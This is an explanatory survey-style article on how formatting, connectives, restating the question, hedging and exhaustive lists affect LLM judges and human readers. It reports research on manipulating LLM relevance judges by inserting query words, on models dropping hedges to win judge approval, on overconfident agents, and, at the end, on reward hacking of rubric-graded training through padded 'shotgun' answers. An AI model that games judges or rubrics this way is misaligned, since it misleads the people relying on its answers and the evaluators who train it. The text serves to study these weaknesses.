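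All the students did better with connectives on questions that required them to infer the link between neighbouring statements, for example that the heat causes the restarts. On a sorting task, which tested their understanding of the text as a whole, students in the pre-vocational track did better with connectives, whatever the layout. Students preparing for university didn't need the connectives as long as the text was continuous. Breaking up a text and removing its connectives may therefore leave even strong students without the help they need, although line breaks alone did not hurt the weaker students.

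The eye-tracking study *Connectives and layout as processing signals* reports that students read more slowly when every sentence starts on a new line. It also reports that connectives speed up their reading, with the largest gain in continuous text.

*Cross-Representational Signaling and Cohesion Support Inferential Comprehension of Text–Picture Documents* reports an experiment comparing texts with more closely linked sentences to texts with less closely linked ones. On four questions about local inferences, readers averaged 1.36 with the more closely linked text and 1.02 with the other. The overall advantage across three kinds of question could have been due to chance (p = 0.063).

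Breaking up a text can help young readers understand it. In experiments with 134 children aged six to nine, comprehension was better when the text appeared in one-sentence segments than when it filled the page. Beginners may need to finish working out one sentence before starting the next, which fluent adult readers don't need to do.

Lists can also help people understand causes when they supplement a text. In two experiments, people read a text and then studied a diagram of its causes and effects, studied a list, or reread the text. Those who studied the diagram or the list answered more questions about indirect causes and solved more new problems than those who reread. But they had already read the full explanation, which a chatbot that answers only in short bullets does not provide.

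No published experiment seems to have measured how formatting affects people's understanding of a chatbot's answers. In the closest large trial of model-written text, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original or simplified texts on subjects including law, finance and biology, then tested them with multiple-choice questions. The simplification changed the wording, so the trial can't isolate an effect of formatting. The same design could test formatting by comparing formatted and unformatted versions of one answer, provided that both versions kept the same connecting words and the test included some "why" questions.

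### Choosing a format for a task

There is a fairly good case for formatting when readers need to find or remember particular items. Somebody who wants to know which of six router lights shows a lost connection can go straight to the right line of a list or table, but might have to read about all six in a paragraph. Writers should use formatting selectively and put anything readers must not miss in the list itself, since readers may remember less of the text around it.

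The evidence that lists help people follow a procedure is less direct. Someone setting up a router has to find their place in the text again after each step, and Seki's readers could do that more easily with a separated list. But none of these layout experiments had people carry out the steps. The one with recipes tested only what readers remembered and thought of the text. Numbering steps is also different from adding more steps, which was associated with worse results for people on Planorama's trivia questions.

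The evidence that connecting words help readers understand why something is true is stronger than the evidence that bullets do. Advice about a router overheating in a cabinet should therefore keep "because", "only when" and "so", whether it is a paragraph or a list. A model judge's or human voter's preference for five fragments without those words is not evidence that the owner will know to open the cabinet door.

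## Repeating the words of the question

An answer to "How long should I hold the reset button on my router?" may begin by repeating the question or by saying "Ten seconds". A text *echoes* a question when it repeats the question's words or closely resembles it. Language models often treat echo as a sign of relevance, and some rate a passage highly when it repeats a question without answering it. Stronger models avoid this mistake in the most obvious cases.

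### Echo without an answer

Here are two (invented) passages that a search for the router question might find:

> People ask how long to hold the reset button on a router.

> Keep the paperclip pressed in for ten seconds, until the power light blinks.

The first passage echoes the question but doesn't answer it. The second answers it in different words. A simple measure of echo is word overlap, or Jaccard similarity:

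$$J = \frac{|Q \cap T|}{|Q \cup T|}$$

Here $Q$ is the set of words in the question and $T$ is the set of words in the text, usually without common words like "the" and "how". Removing common words from the question leaves "long", "hold", "reset", "button" and "router". The first passage contains all five plus "people" and "ask", so its overlap is 5/7, or 0.71. The second passage contains none of the five and scores zero.

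*Embedding similarity* compares meanings as well as words. A language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and is trained to give similar lists to texts about similar things. Suppose a list had only two numbers, one for how much a text concerns routers and one for how much it concerns cooking. A question at (3, 0) and a guide at (4, 1) point in nearly the same direction, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.97. A recipe at (0, 5) has a cosine of zero with the question. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, most of which have no simple interpretation.

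An embedding can reflect that the paperclip passage is about resetting a device, but it can still place the first passage closer to the question because that passage nearly repeats it. High embedding similarity may therefore come from repeated wording, relevance or both, so it isn't necessarily a mistake for a model to favour similar texts.

### Which side of an argument a model takes

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied how language models answer a question when two web pages disagree. They used GPT-4 to write contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They searched Google for pages on each side and took the most relevant passage from each page. They then gave a model one "yes" passage and one "no" passage and told it to answer using only those two passages.

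A paragraph's convincingness is its win rate, the share of trials in which the model gives the answer that the paragraph supports:

$$\text{WR}(p) = \frac{1}{2|O|}\sum_{o \in O}\big([f(p,o)=s] + [f(o,p)=s]\big)$$

Here $s$ is the answer that paragraph $p$ supports, $O$ is the set of paragraphs on the other side, and $f(p,o)$ is the model's answer when it reads $p$ first and $o$ second. Brackets equal 1 or 0, as in the formula for skew. A paragraph with six opponents is in twelve trials, and if the model answers $s$ in nine of them, the paragraph's win rate is 75 percent. Every paragraph in the analysis had at least five opponents.

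Win rates did not correlate with readability or with the number of different words in a paragraph. They rose with the embedding similarity between the paragraph and the question, strongly for Llama 2, Vicuna, WizardLM and Claude Instant. They also rose, but less, with the length of the longest run of words the paragraph shared with the question. Since embedding similarity was the better predictor, the models may have been responding to how directly a paragraph addressed the question, and not only to its wording.

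Unlike the other models, GPT-4 showed no strong correlation between similarity and win rate, but its result comes from 38 paragraphs, compared with 242 to 334 for the others. In a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.32 to be distinguishable from zero, so GPT-4 may have had a moderate preference that the test missed.

Wan and colleagues also asked for a direct credibility rating, from one to five, for each paragraph. These ratings had little relation to the win rates. A model that grades pages may favour different pages from a model that answers from them, much as GPT-4o on Planorama gave high ratings to plans that it was slow to use.

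### Adding the question or adding references

To test causes, Wan and colleagues edited the "yes" paragraphs, mostly with Claude Instant. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with that, four edits meant to increase relevance raised the win rate substantially:

- putting a sentence at the top announcing that the text is about the question, followed by the question itself
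- rewriting the text to emphasise the answer and use many of the question's keywords
- adding sentences that contain such keywords
- adding one sentence that makes the paragraph's answer obvious

Six other edits had either no effect or a negative effect. These added scientific references, contact details or more information about the general topic, or made the text more objective, confident or technical. Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on relevance and largely ignore features that people find important.

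Of the four successful edits, only the first does little more than repeat the question's words. It announces the subject without supporting either side, so it gives the model no reason to answer "yes". The added sentence about the answer makes a new claim. In the example, the question is whether producing bottled water takes more water than the bottle holds, and the added sentence states that it does. Perhaps a model should give weight to such a plain statement when the rest of the paragraph is hard to interpret. The keyword edit also adds whole sentences, which may contain arguments.

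The model isn't clearly at fault for ignoring the added references either. Claude Instant inserted them without looking anything up, and the model couldn't check them because it was told to use only the two texts. The comparison with people also relies on earlier research into how people judge websites. Nobody in this experiment read the edited paragraphs, so it can't show how many people the same announcement would have swayed.

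More recent models do respond to explicit sources. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) had thirteen models choose between conflicting pieces of information. All of them preferred information with a named source to information without one, and they generally ranked governments above newspapers and newspapers above individuals. Wan and colleagues had left out web addresses and publication dates, so their models had few such cues. Nobody seems to have repeated their experiment on the leading models of 2025 or 2026.

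### Model-written passages and real web pages

Language models tend to repeat the question's words when they write, which may lead model readers to favor model-written text. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) paired a Wikipedia passage with a model-written one in cases where only one of them led to the right answer. When only the Wikipedia passage did, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models answered just 15 to 22 percent of questions correctly, although each had answered all of them correctly with that passage alone. On one set of trivia questions, word overlap with the question averaged 0.37 for the model-written passages and 0.18 for the Wikipedia passages.

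The preference for model-written text was generally stronger where this gap in similarity was larger. This is only a correlation, because the researchers found it hard to make a model answer a question without repeating its words. The less similar passages often required the reader to recognise a synonym or draw an inference, so they may also have been harder to use. Repeating the question's words can't fully explain the preference, because it weakened considerably when the researchers cut the model-written passages short but kept their similarity to the question about the same. Wikipedia passages in such systems usually break off at a fixed length, which puts them at a disadvantage.

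Repeating the words of the question had much less influence on ordinary web text. In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) collected 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites and 5,490 pieces of evidence, mostly from web searches. They measured how far each piece moved a model's verdict towards the position the evidence supported. For example, if supporting evidence raises the probability of "true" from 0.4 to 0.7, that is half of the possible rise of 0.6. The full score averages such changes over the answers "true", "false" and "none".

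For Llama 3.1 8B, the overlap between claim and evidence barely predicted this score on real text. In an older collection of artificial passages, overlap had been the best predictor for supporting evidence. When real text refuted the claim, its coming from a fact-checking site mattered more than overlap, possibly because such sites discuss the claim directly and assertively.

Both kinds of result can be right. Wan and colleagues made two paragraphs compete for one answer, so a slight preference for one paragraph could decide it, while Hagström and colleagues gave the model only one piece of evidence at a time. Web evidence also varies in many other ways that can hide a small effect of wording. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), an overview that includes this research, adds that passages very similar to the question are harder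 to find in real searches.

### Relevance labels for search engines

To evaluate a search engine, researchers need to know which of the passages it finds are relevant. Trained assessors traditionally label each passage from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (dedicated to the question and containing the exact answer). LLM judges now do some of this work because they are faster and cheaper.

*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models with human assessors. The best models agreed with the assessors about as well as assessors in earlier studies had agreed with one another. But when a model wrongly labelled a passage relevant, the passage often contained the words of the query. The passages GPT-4o wrongly labelled relevant contained 81 percent of the query words on average, compared with 71 percent for the passages it correctly rejected.

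The researchers then inserted queries into passages of 100 random words. These passages are nonsense, so the correct label is always 0. With a short prompt that asked only for a number, GPT-4 labelled about 26 percent of them perfectly relevant. It made fewer errors when the prompt also asked for an explanation or broke the judgment into steps. GPT-4o was highly resistant to the inserted queries, especially in the nonsense passages. All the models made more errors when the query appeared in a real but irrelevant passage, although GPT-4 then mostly gave a label of 1, which means the passage is related to the query but doesn't answer it.

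Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, separated echo from relevance more cleanly. They took passages that both assessors and models had labelled irrelevant and added one sentence at the start. For the query "do goldfish grow", the sentence took one of three forms:

| Added sentence | Repeats the query's words | Answers the query |
|---|---|---|
| Orange cyprinids keep increasing in size throughout their lives | No | Yes |
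| The terms "goldfish" and "grow" are an example of word grouping | Yes | No |
| Do goldfish grow | Yes | No |

A judge that responded only to relevance would raise its label for the passage with the added answer and leave the other two at 0. Gemma 3 4B gave similar labels whether the added sentence contained the answer or only listed the query's words. When the added sentence was the bare query, it labelled most of the passages perfectly relevant. Qwen 3 8B mostly kept the passages with listed words at 0, and both Qwen and Mistral 7B were fairly robust to the bare query. These are small models, so the results are weak evidence about the largest judges of 2026.

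Yu and colleagues also conclude that models undervalue answers worded differently from the question, because most models gave the first kind of passage a 1 or a 2 and seldom a 3. A 2 is arguably the right label, since on this scale it covers an answer buried in unrelated text. A 1 would be too low, but a person who didn't know that goldfish are cyprinids might also give it. The study did not have people label the edited passages.

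### Pages that answer engines cite

An answer engine, such as ChatGPT with web search, finds pages and writes an answer that cites some of them, and website owners want theirs to be cited. In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) had a language model rewrite pages in nine ways, including adding more keywords from the query. GPT-3.5 then wrote an answer from five search results, and they measured the edited page's visibility by how much of the answer drew on it. They report that the most effective edits added citations, quotations and statistics, and could raise a page's visibility by up to 40 percent.

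References did not make paragraphs more convincing to the models that Wan and colleagues tested, but convincing a model is a different outcome from having it use material from a page. An engine writing a long answer can use a page's statistic or quotation without accepting the page's conclusion. These edits also add content, so they are not purely surface changes. *Think Before Writing* (Liu and Xu, 2026) likewise found that a page's overall content influenced citation more than isolated changes to its words.

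In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) examined engines running on recent, lightweight models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Over 90 days, they collected answers to 651 questions about home internet in the United States. They compared each page only with other pages on the same website, because popular sites get cited more for reasons unrelated to a page's wording.

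Pages got 15.5 percent more citations for each standard deviation increase in how close a paragraph was in meaning to one of the questions, and 9.1 percent more for each standard deviation increase in plain word overlap. Pages whose titles matched a question got more citations from Gemini but not from ChatGPT, which rewrites each question into its own search queries. Nobody edited these pages to change how well they matched the questions, so the better-matching pages may have got more citations because they contained better answers.

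Consultants often recommend a block of frequently asked questions, a common way to put users' questions on a page. Across different websites, pages with such a block had 18.1 percent more citations than pages without one. Among pages on the same website, those with a block had 3.4 percent fewer, a difference that could be due to chance. The apparent benefit arose because popular sites use these blocks more often.

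How well a page matches the question seems to matter mainly during the search, before the model writes anything. ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had found. Within a website, whether the search found a page explained 32 percent of the variation in ChatGPT's citations, while the page's properties explained 2.8 percent. Adding the user's exact words to a page is therefore a poor strategy, since the search engine may never receive those words.

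### What a restated question does for people

According to credibility research cited by Wan and colleagues, people judge a text by other cues, including who wrote it, what sources it gives and how neutral it sounds. But Alaofi and colleagues point to evidence that words matching the question also sway human assessors. On Planorama, voters favoured trivia plans that shared more words with the question, though the overlap had no clear relation to anyone's success.

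The echo experiments described here recorded labels, citations and models' answers. None tested whether repeating the question's words helps people find a fact or carry out an instruction.

Whether repeating the question helps probably depends on how the reader reached the text. Someone scanning a support page for the reset time can use the heading "How long should I hold the reset button?" to find the right paragraph. Someone who has just typed that question already knows it, so an opening sentence that repeats it only delays the answer, which is ten seconds. A restatement can also reveal a misunderstanding. From the words "To erase all your settings and start again", a person who only wanted to restart the router can see that these are the wrong instructions, but those words help because they add information that the question did not contain.

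## Confident tone

An answer to the router question can be "Ten seconds", "Definitely ten seconds" or "Probably ten seconds". A word like "definitely" is a *strengthener*, and a word like "probably" is a *hedge*. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts both using short word lists. Its hedges include "might", "perhaps", "seems" and "unclear", and its strengtheners include "clearly", "obviously" and "certainly". A match doesn't count if "not" or a similar word comes just before it, because "not clearly" expresses doubt.

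LLM judges usually give hedged answers lower scores, even when the answers are correct. People are more likely to follow answers without hedges, including wrong ones. A writer that drops its hedges to score higher with LLM judges can therefore lead people into more mistakes, depending on how often the writer is right.

### What it costs to drop a hedge

Suppose a helpline answers questions about routers. Checking an answer takes a customer 2 minutes and always reveals any mistake, while following a wrong answer wastes 20 minutes. Customers check the hedged answers and follow the unhedged ones immediately.

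Suppose a helpline's hedges lead each customer to spend 2 minutes checking its answer, and following a wrong answer wastes 20 minutes. If the helpline is right 99 percent of the time, following its answers unchecked wastes an average of 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 minutes, so dropping the hedges saves each customer 1.8 minutes. If it is right 60 percent of the time, the average waste is 8 minutes, so each customer loses 6 minutes when the hedges are dropped. The break-even point is 90 percent accuracy, and it rises when wrong answers waste more time. If a wrong answer wasted 300 minutes, customers should check even a helpline that is right 99 percent of the time.

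*Calibration* is the match between the confidence a writer expresses and how often the writer is right. "Definitely ten seconds" is a confident answer whoever gives it, but it is well calibrated only if the writer's "definitely" answers are nearly always right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, define as

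$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here the $n$ answers fall into $M$ groups by expressed confidence. $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in group $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share that are right, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average expressed confidence. If customers take every plain answer to be 99 percent certain, the helpline's error is zero when it is right 99 percent of the time and 0.39 when it is right 60 percent of the time.

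Hedges can have a low calibration error without being useful. A helpline that is right 80 percent of the time could begin every answer with "I'm about 80 percent sure". Its calibration error would be zero, but customers still couldn't tell which answers to check. Tao and colleagues therefore also measure separation, which is how often a randomly chosen right answer sounds more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one. The helpline would score 0.5, the same as guessing.

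Both measures require turning words into numbers. Tao and colleagues had online workers rate 10,000 hedged sentences from 0 to 100, five times each. They kept 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings, discarding those far from what careful workers typically gave. Some of the discarded ratings were surely careless, but others may have come from people who read the same hedge differently, so the scale probably makes hedges look more precise than they are.

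### How model readers grade hedged answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether hedges and strengtheners change a judge's verdict on a fact. GPT-4o added a common hedge or strengthener to each of 2,000 answers to factual questions, and people checked the wording. A judge then compared each answer with a reference answer and decided whether it was correct. In a second test, the judge chose between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction.

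The first three columns of the table show the percentage of GPT-4's correct answers that each judge accepted. The last two show the percentage of pairs in which the judge picked the correct response, first when both responses were plain and then when only the correct one was hedged.

| Judge | Plain | With strengthener | With hedge | Pairs: both plain | Pairs: correct one hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
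| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 | 77.0 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 | 88.5 | 72.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 77.3 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 92.9 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 | 93.3 | 88.3 |

Every judge except GPT-4 Turbo accepted fewer correct answers when the answers contained a hedge. Strengtheners also lowered acceptance for most judges, but by less. The researchers conclude that more capable judges are steadier. The results for pairs of answers support this, but on single answers, hedges led to a drop of 19 points for GPT-4o and 5 points for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

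These judges only had to decide whether an answer was correct. If they had been judging overall helpfulness, they would have had some reason to prefer a correct answer without a hedge, since the hedge makes people check something that was right. Hedges also made GPT-4o less likely to accept wrong answers, and its acceptance rate for GPT-4's wrong answers fell from 17.9 to 11.4 percent. A writer rewarded when this judge accepts its answers would therefore gain by dropping its hedges, whether the answers were right or wrong.

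Some of the penalty may be for awkward wording. One edited answer says that "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds". Another begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a judge could mistake for a refusal. But when nine people, three for each version, checked 100 of the answers against the references, they were right 87.3 percent of the time with plain or strengthened answers and 87.0 percent with hedged ones. They were checking facts, so their accuracy doesn't show which version they would have preferred.

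The penalty for hedging can reverse a comparison between two models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, a stronger GPT model beat a weaker one in 58.6 percent of comparisons. With hedges added to its answers, the stronger model won 22.8 percent.

Hedged answers also do worse when there is no reference answer. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, had seven language models score answers to job-interview questions on a five-point scale. Each answer had a confident version and a hedged version with the same content, but the hedged version used phrases such as "I think" and "it seems". The confident answers averaged 3.276 and the hedged ones 2.610, about 20 percent lower. The abstract's figure of 25.6 percent is close to the gap divided by the hedged score. The models were also more likely to recommend rejecting candidates who hedged or advancing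 them only with reservations.

In an interview, "I think" may be a polite habit unrelated to how sure the candidate is. Kharchenko and colleagues cite research in which women used 22.1 hedges per thousand words in interviews and men 20.3. A penalty for hedging could therefore disadvantage women, though the difference in hedging is small. The models' assessments seldom explicitly gave hedging as a reason. The most common criticism was missing detail, which appeared in 60 of 66 final assessments of hedged interviews and 53 of 66 of confident ones, although the hedged and confident interviews had the same content.

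How much a confident tone sways a judge also depends on the prompt. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two answers more assertive. With an ordinary prompt, this shifted the probability that a judge would choose that answer by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the judge. The shift was 8 to 14 points with a second prompt, which had the judge consider qualities such as fluency and authority, and at most 2 points with a third. With the second prompt, the judges' explanations also changed even when the verdict stayed the same.

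These results seem to conflict with the penalty for strengtheners, and with Wan and colleagues' finding that a more confident style did not make a paragraph more convincing to models. One possible explanation is that judges favour assertive answers but object to explicit claims of certainty. "Hold the button for ten seconds" is assertive, while "I am absolutely certain that you should hold the button for ten seconds" adds words that a careful judge could find odd. The studies also used different judges and tasks, and none compared the two kinds of confidence directly.

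All these judges could only read. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) notes the same limit in earlier research on judges' biases, and studies judges that can run commands and gather evidence. In one example, two judges each confirmed that a database had transferred all 200 of its rows, but one of them had also seen a false warning attributed to an expert and still marked the transfer as a failure. Such a warning is a different cue from a confident tone, but the example suggests that checking the facts may not be enough to make a judge ignore such cues.

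Developers sometimes explicitly ask the judge to favor confident answers. *Beacon* (2025), a study of models that agree with users too readily, includes a grading prompt with instructions to "reward conviction and directness" and punish evasive answers. This is reasonable, since a model can use vagueness to avoid contradicting someone. The judge must also require the confident stance to be justified and prefer the more informative and correct answer. But the final instruction is to choose the response with the strongest conviction and the most direct advice, so a justifiably cautious answer could still lose to a bolder one.

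### What people do with confident answers

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested how hedges affect people's accuracy. The researchers asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people couldn't answer from memory. Some participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. Everyone could use other sources.

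One group saw only plain answers. For two other groups, half the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). A fourth group got no answers from the system. The table shows the percentage of questions each group answered correctly.

| Group | All questions | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
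| Plain answers | 63.9 | 88.5 | 33.0 |
| First-person hedges | 72.8 | 90.2 | 47.8 |
| Impersonal hedges | 67.9 | 88.7 | 40.1 |
| No system | 74.2 | 77.9 | 64.7 |

First-person hedges raised people's accuracy by about 9 points overall, mainly because people followed fewer wrong answers. The smaller gain from impersonal hedges could be due to chance. Even with first-person hedges, people did much worse on the questions the system got wrong than people who had no system. Nearly everyone without the system searched the internet themselves, while only about a fifth of those with plain answers did.

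Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so the hedges gave no information about which answers were wrong. They probably helped because the system was wrong half the time and people trusted it too much. With a more accurate system, the same hedges could do harm. When the system was right, people in the impersonal group answered 94.8 percent of questions correctly if its answer was plain and 83.1 percent if it was hedged. When the system was wrong, they answered 32.8 percent correctly if its answer was plain and 48.0 percent if it was hedged. If these effects stayed the same, hedging an answer would lower people's accuracy once the system was right more than about 57 percent of the time. These estimates come from an exploratory analysis, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

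People liked the system less when it hedged in the first person, even though they did better on their tasks. Their desire to use it fell from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, and one participant called its answers "very non-committal". Microsoft, where most of the researchers worked, includes first-person hedges in its design guidance, but warns that such measures can backfire and advises developers to test them with their own users.

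People seem to treat a plain answer as a confident one, so removing a hedge can have the same effect on a reader as claiming certainty. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 people trivia questions about capital cities and only the opening words of an AI agent's answers. Participants chose to rely on the agent nearly 90 percent of the time after a confident opening such as "I'm certain it's", and about as often after a plain one such as "The answer is". After a hedge such as "I think it's", they chose to look up the answer about 90 percent of the time.

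Zhou and colleagues then ran a game in which hedges did carry information. In each of 50 rounds, a participant chose between relying on the agent and looking up the answer later, and then learned whether the choice was right. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up scored zero. Half the answers were wrong, so always relying on the agent would also have totaled zero.

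In one version, the agent used strengtheners only with right answers and hedges only with wrong ones, and people made the right choice 97 percent of the time. In another, the agent expressed certainty about five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. People made the right choice 76 percent of the time in those rounds and only 86 percent in the remaining 30, although the agent's wording was reliable again by then. When the agent instead hedged five right answers, people recovered and made the right choice 98 percent of the time in the later rounds.

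Early overconfidence may therefore do more lasting damage than early doubt. But each version had only 25 participants, and Zhou and colleagues excluded the worst-performing fifth to remove people who weren't trying. Participants also reached 97 percent with perfectly accurate hedges, which real systems never produce, so the figure doesn't show how well people would do with an actual chatbot.

### Useful and empty hedges

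Language-model judges may penalize hedging only because people dislike it. People do seem to dislike it slightly. In the human comparisons used to train one open reward model, Zhou and colleagues found hedges in 4.47 percent of the preferred texts and 5.02 percent of the rejected ones. The reward model gave openings with a hedge an average score of −1.86, compared with 0.82 for those with a strengthener and 4.03 for plain ones. The human choices are harder to interpret than these scores because the hedged texts may also have been worse in other ways.

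The objection is stronger when every answer is hedged. Suppose the helpline gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. If it hedges 20 answers, 15 of which are wrong, customers who check those 20 and follow the rest spend 40 minutes checking and lose 100 minutes to the five remaining mistakes, for a total of 140 minutes. If it hedges all 100, customers have the same choice as they would with no hedges. They can check everything, which takes 200 minutes, or check nothing and lose 400 minutes to mistakes.

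A hedge is therefore informative only if hedged answers are wrong more often than the others. "Results may vary" at the end of every answer is boilerplate, and a judge could ignore it without harm, though some rubrics give credit for such disclaimers. Removing that line is a surface change, but removing the 20 selective hedges takes away a warning that those answers are more likely to be wrong.

Models' hedges give some information about whether an answer is right, though less than they could. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues gave nine models multiple-choice questions with four options. With an ordinary prompt, only about 5 percent of the answers contained a hedge or a strengthener (a phrase that expresses certainty). Across all the prompts, most of which asked for one or the other, answers with a strengthener were right 53 percent of the time and answers with a hedge 32 percent.

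Telling a model to hedge when uncertain can make its wording a better guide to whether its answers are right. On a set of hard factual questions, GPT-5 mini was right only about 20 percent of the time. When Tao and colleagues gave it this instruction, its calibration error fell from 0.48 to 0.34 and its separation rose from 0.76 to 0.81. For Qwen3 235B, a large open model, separation rose from 0.51, barely better than guessing, to 0.70. The wording became more informative, but nobody used the answers to make a decision.

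Another goal is for a model's wording to match its own uncertainty. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, score this as

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big|\text{dec}(A_n) - \text{conf}(A_n)\big|$$

where $A_n$ is one of the $N$ claims in an answer, $\text{dec}(A_n)$ is how decisively the model states it, and $\text{conf}(A_n)$ is the share of 20 further attempts that agree with it. If a model states a claim flatly, with a decisiveness of 1, but only 12 of the 20 attempts agree, the score is 0.6. Most of the 16 models they tested did badly without special instructions.

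Prompts that made the models reflect on their confidence improved the score by up to 61 percent, and people preferred the resulting answers in 83 percent of comparisons. The abstract says the comparisons were with the models' original answers, while the introduction says they were with answers to a simpler request to express uncertainty. People may therefore accept hedges, or even like them, when they are in the right places. But a model that makes the same mistake in all 20 attempts gets a perfect score for stating it flatly, so a high score doesn't protect readers from consistent errors.

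Models can also badly misjudge how well they have done. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) had agents estimate their chance of success after finishing a task. In the worst case, a Gemini model predicted success 77 percent of the time but succeeded on 22 percent of tasks. Agents told to look for bugs in the work tended to give the best-calibrated estimates, but they were still overconfident.

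A model may describe a probability with the wrong phrase even when it has the right number. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, sets of simulated predictions and asked them to choose a phrase for each, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase when shown the same predictions again, but their phrases did not reliably follow the order of the probabilities. They did worse when describing how uncertain a prediction was. Giving them the relevant numbers directly did not solve the problem, so part of the difficulty is putting a probability into words. Most of the nine models were small, and models also scored lower if they used only a few of the phrases.

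A specific hedge might help readers more than a general one. "I'm not sure, but it seems to be ten seconds" expresses doubt, but "Probably ten seconds, but some models need thirty, so watch for the light to blink" also explains what could be wrong and how to check it. Participants in the experiments by Kim and Zhou saw only general hedges, so those results don't show how much a specific one would add.

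## Exhaustive enumeration

*Enumeration* means listing every item that might be relevant, whereas *completeness* means including everything the reader needs. If someone asks a chatbot how to reset a router, the three steps alone may be a complete answer. An answer that also lists fourteen possible causes of the fault, six ways to prevent the next one and a reminder to consult a professional is still incomplete if it omits how long to hold the button.

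Most items added to a list are new claims, so enumeration is a surface feature only when the list spells out what the text already said. Graders can still mistake a long list for a complete answer, especially when they grade with a rubric.

### How a rubric rewards a shotgun answer

In the general form that Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give for rubric rewards, each criterion has a score and a weight, and the reward is the weighted sum. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this version:

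$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge decides that the criterion describes the answer and 0 otherwise. An answer earns points for having the properties with positive weights and for avoiding those with negative weights.

Here is an invented five-criterion rubric for the router question. The focused answer gives only the steps, while the shotgun answer adds everything else the model could generate on the topic.

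| Criterion | Weight | Focused answer | Shotgun answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to hold the reset button for ten seconds | 5 | yes | yes |
| Says which light shows that the reset has worked | 3 | yes | yes |
| Explains how to reconnect | 3 | yes | yes |
| Lists at least three causes of a lost connection | 2 | no | yes |
| Advises calling the internet provider if the problem continues | 2 | no | yes |
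| **Score** | 15 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

Suppose the shotgun answer also claims that a reset keeps the owner's old password, which is false. It would still score 1.00, because no criterion concerns the password. A sixth criterion, with a weight of −5 for false statements about what a reset erases, would reverse the ranking, giving the focused answer 16 points out of 20 and the shotgun answer 15. But whoever writes the rubric has to anticipate that mistake, and an answer with thirty items has thirty chances to make a mistake nobody anticipated. A criterion against all false statements would cover these mistakes, but the judge would then have to check every claim in the answer, which is much harder than looking for one particular mistake.

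The writing model usually can't see the rubric, so it has to guess what the criteria are. If an extra item has even a small chance of matching one, and no criterion penalises it, adding it raises the expected score. A person has to spend time reading the item, and gains from it only if

$$u\,b > c + q\,h$$

where $u$ is the chance that the reader needs the item, $b$ is the time it then saves, $c$ is the time it takes to read, $q$ is the chance that it is wrong and $h$ is the time a wrong item wastes. Suppose a tip takes 5 seconds to read and has a 2 percent chance of saving 2 minutes. It saves 2.4 seconds on average, so even if it is never wrong, the reader loses 2.6 seconds. Thirty such tips would waste over a minute and could only raise the score on the rubric.

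### Points that a stronger judge would refuse

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. The model wrote 16 answers to a prompt at a time, and the training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), made answers that scored above the group's average more likely. In each subject, GPT-4o mini graded the answers in one run and GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate judge, in another.

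A panel of three leading models that took no part in the training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the results. Their grades make it possible to separate judge error, where the training judge awards points that the panel does not under the same rubric, from failures of the rubric itself, which can favour a worse answer even when the judge applies it correctly.

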